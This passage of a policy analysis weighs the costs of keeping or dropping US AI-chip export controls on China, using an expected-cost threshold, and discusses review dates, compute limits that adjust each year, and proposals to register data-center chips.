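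Governments might get very little warning of the change Byrnes expects. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability could take only zero to 30 person-years of work. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months, which is less time than the United States has usually needed to revise its chip rules.

### Keeping or dropping the controls

Officials have to decide before they know which of these changes, if any, is coming. The table gives the main cost of each choice.

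| | Compute stays the binding input | Compute stops being the binding input |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the controls** | Lost sales, friction with allies and more Chinese investment in its own chips, in return for a lead | The same costs with little benefit, and a false sense of security |
| **Drop the controls** | China can train better models and run many more of them | The United States loses a hedge in case a later method needs many chips again |

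Let p be the probability that compute stays the binding input. If L is the net loss from wrongly dropping the controls and K is the net loss from wrongly keeping them, keeping them has the lower expected cost when

p > K / (K + L).

If dropping the controls by mistake would do four times as much harm as keeping them by mistake, they are worth keeping as long as there is more than a 20 percent chance that compute will remain the input that limits AI progress. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey Ding that a short lead is worth little might think that keeping them by mistake is twice as harmful as dropping them by mistake, and would want a probability above 67 percent. The disagreement about the controls is therefore partly about how much a lead is worth, which better forecasts of AI methods wouldn't settle.

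Neither mistake is easy to undo. Chips sold to China keep working for years, even if the government that allowed the sales changes its mind. And allowing sales again hasn't persuaded Beijing to give up on domestic chips, so dropping the controls now would recover only some of the lost business and influence.

The table also treats the controls as a single policy, but different changes in AI would weaken different parts of it. If returns to training flattened early, limits on single training clusters would lose most of their value, but limits on China's total compute might not. A shortage of American electricity would be a poor reason to drop either. Evidence that AI systems were doing most of the research would be a reason to tighten limits on inference chips, even if each new model took less compute to train.

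### Review dates and adjustable rules

A review date would force officials to justify each rule again as the evidence changed. The five-year limit in the original MATCH Act would give companies some certainty, but a new method could spread long before the deadline. A fixed expiry date also gives Chinese buyers a reason to wait and American officials a reason to renew the rule in a hurry. Congress could require an earlier review if independent testers confirmed one of the warning signs, such as a small team matching frontier models without copying them.

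Rules that adjust automatically avoid some of the delay. A cap set at a fraction of the best American chip's performance accounts for better hardware but not better methods. Officials could instead lower a limit each year by the estimated fall in required compute. At a threefold yearly fall, the foreign data center limit would drop from the equivalent of 758 H100s to about 253 after one year and 84 after two. At a tenfold yearly fall, it would drop to about 8 after two years. Published estimates vary even more widely, so companies would have good grounds to dispute whatever rate officials chose. Such a formula also couldn't respond if AI progress came to depend less on chips and more on electricity or experience.

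Aarne and Petrie, writing about international agreements to monitor AI chips, prefer renegotiating limits on clusters regularly to adjusting them by an automatic formula. They would tighten the limits if AI systems trained on the clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and loosen them if monitoring or other safeguards worked well. They argue that rules only have to keep up with the best models, because those with the most compute can use their better models for defense, but that argument fails if returns to compute flatten early.

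Making rules faster can leave less room for public input. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, describes a proposal to keep AI regulation flexible, which might include letting agencies skip public comment on some rules. By the proposal's own account, this would weaken democratic legitimacy. Companies and outside researchers would also have less chance to point out that a limit covers the wrong property of a chip, a mistake American officials have already made more than once.

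Aarne and Petrie also suggest registering data center chips at a low threshold, well before anyone knows whether smaller clusters are dangerous. Registration would be cheap and would make it much easier to extend controls later. But they would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and Byrnes expects someone to train the most powerful AI on those.
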